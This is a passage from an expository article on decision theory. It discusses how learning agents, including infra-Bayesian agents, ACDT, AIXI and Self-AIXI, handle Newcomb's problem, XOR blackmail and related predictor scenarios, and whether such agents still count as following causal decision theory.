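But the agent didn't learn any of this. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the forecast depends on its policy, and they note that it had nothing left to learn. Any agent that maximised the formula above would have made the same choices. A CDT agent would too if it could choose its policy before the predictor read it, because the policy would then influence the forecast. The experiment shows that the program can represent such a predictor, but it doesn't show that an agent could discover one.

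Another experiment did require the agent to learn. It chose repeatedly between two levers, and in "risky" worlds the lever that paid out more often could also cause a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a conventional agent that had expected only 1% to be risky fell short of the best policy by a median of about 610. The infra-Bayesian agent fell short by a median of only 9.6 because it prepared for the worst. This caution reduced its reward when 99% of worlds were safe. It then fell short by 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a conventional agent with an accurate prior.

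*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* studies this learning theoretically. It gives the agent a hypothesis under which the predictor is perfect and any act that departs from the forecast is a contradiction. Contradictions count as zero loss, so a policy's worst case is one where the predictor forecast it correctly. If the agent has this hypothesis and does nearly as well as possible over many rounds, it must come to take one box in Newcomb's problem. With similar hypotheses, it must come to refuse to pay in XOR blackmail, and its best policy in counterfactual mugging is to pay.

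These results rely on a condition called *pseudocausality*. Roughly, every bad policy must sometimes lead to a situation where it acts differently from the best one. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if it predicts that the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. An agent disposed to take both never sees a full box, so it can't learn from its record what it would gain by responding differently to one, and it may learn to expect an empty box forever. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, the agent sees full boxes, and over enough rounds the best policy for its hypothesis is the one that earns the million.

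### Is this still causal decision theory?

Suppose an agent has faced the predictor 1,000 times, treats the box's contents as depending on its choice, and so takes one box when it applies CDT's formula. We might say that it follows CDT with a false belief, that it follows CDT with an unusual concept of cause, or that it follows a different theory.

We can check whether an agent has a false belief by asking what it expects in unusual cases. For example, it might reach for one box but take both because somebody jogs its arm. If the foresight hypothesis is true, the million will still be there, and an agent that expects it to vanish is wrong about how the box works. That agent still follows ordinary CDT, and a few accidents of this kind would correct its belief.

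Another agent might expect the million to stay, and agree that nothing it does today can change what is in a sealed box. If it still says that its decision "influences" the contents, it is using the word for a different relation. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* describes one such relation, in which a person controls what happens after every run of their decision procedure, including a run inside a predictor. On this account, the agent's decision affects the box because the predictor ran the agent's procedure before filling it.

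CDT can sometimes recommend taking one box using only the ordinary concept of cause. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate your thoughts, so you couldn't tell whether you were the real participant or the simulation. If you are the simulation, your choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose that you care about the real participant's winnings, and let *s* be your credence that you are the simulation. CDT then recommends one box when 1,000,000*s* > 1,000(1 − *s*), that is, when *s* is above 1/1,001. Neal thinks you should take both boxes when the predictor is less accurate and works from statistics about groups of people.

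Lewis and Joyce left room for disagreement about what causal influence is, so a broader concept doesn't automatically take an agent outside CDT. But if every lasting correlation between acts and outcomes counted as influence, causal decision theorists would lose their reason for taking both boxes, which is that the contents stay the same whatever the agent does. ACDT also gives a different pattern of advice from both of the older theories:

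| | CDT, if certain of no influence | EDT | ACDT, after enough experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Guessing game, one round at a time | Play | Leave | Leave |
| XOR blackmail, after a letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

ACDT is therefore best regarded as a separate theory that borrows CDT's method of calculation. AIXI is harder to classify. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as an agent that believes it acts on its environment from outside, which resembles CDT's treatment of acts as interventions. But AIXI has no notion of physical causation separate from the correlations it learns. The classification of a variant called Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later acts instead of planning them, depends on how one defines the values it assigns to acts. According to *Limit-Computable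 Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), one definition would make it a kind of causal decision theorist instead of an evidential one.
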